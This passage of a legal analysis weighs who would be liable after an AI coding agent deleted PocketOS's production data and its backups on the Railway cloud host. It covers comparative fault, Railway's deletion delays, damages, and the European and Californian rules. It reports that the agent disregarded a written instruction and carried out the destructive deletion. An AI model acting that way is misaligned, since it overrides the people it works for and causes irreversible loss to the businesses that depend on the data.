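| Railway, the cloud host | One command deleted the data and its backups at once | PocketOS should have kept a copy elsewhere |

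The strongest argument against PocketOS would be that it had no separate backup. If one cost $200 and the risk was anywhere near 1%, the company was careless too. In many American states, a claimant's own share of the fault reduces the award, and a claimant who is more than half responsible gets nothing. On a loss of $100,000, PocketOS would recover $51,000 if it were 49% at fault, but nothing at 51%.

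Railway could have guarded against the loss at little expense by delaying the deletion. Tyson reports for Tom's Hardware that Railway recovered the data and then extended its existing policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours to cover more of them. American courts generally don't accept an improvement made after an accident as proof of negligence, because doing so might discourage companies from making improvements. But PocketOS could point out that Railway delayed some deletions before the accident, which suggests that it knew of the danger and could afford the remedy.

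The recovery also reduces the damages, because PocketOS could no longer claim the value of the data, only costs such as lost business and staff time. Many American courts do not allow negligence or product claims for purely financial losses like these, which leaves businesses to rely on their contracts. Any limits on liability in those contracts could therefore matter more than who was careless. The new European directive would not help PocketOS, because it is a company and lost professional data. In California, AB 316 would stop the defendants from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but not from blaming the token or the missing backup.

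The rental businesses might in turn claim against PocketOS for the interruption. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of them cannot operate without its software. The success of any claim would depend on what PocketOS had promised about keeping the service running.

A court would still have to decide whether an online coding agent is a product or a service, whether deleted data counts as damaged property, and how much an agent's disregard of a written instruction counts against the companies that built it. The division of fault is especially hard to predict because a jury would have to divide it among four companies, each of which could have prevented the loss. The Tesla jury had to weigh one driver against one manufacturer.
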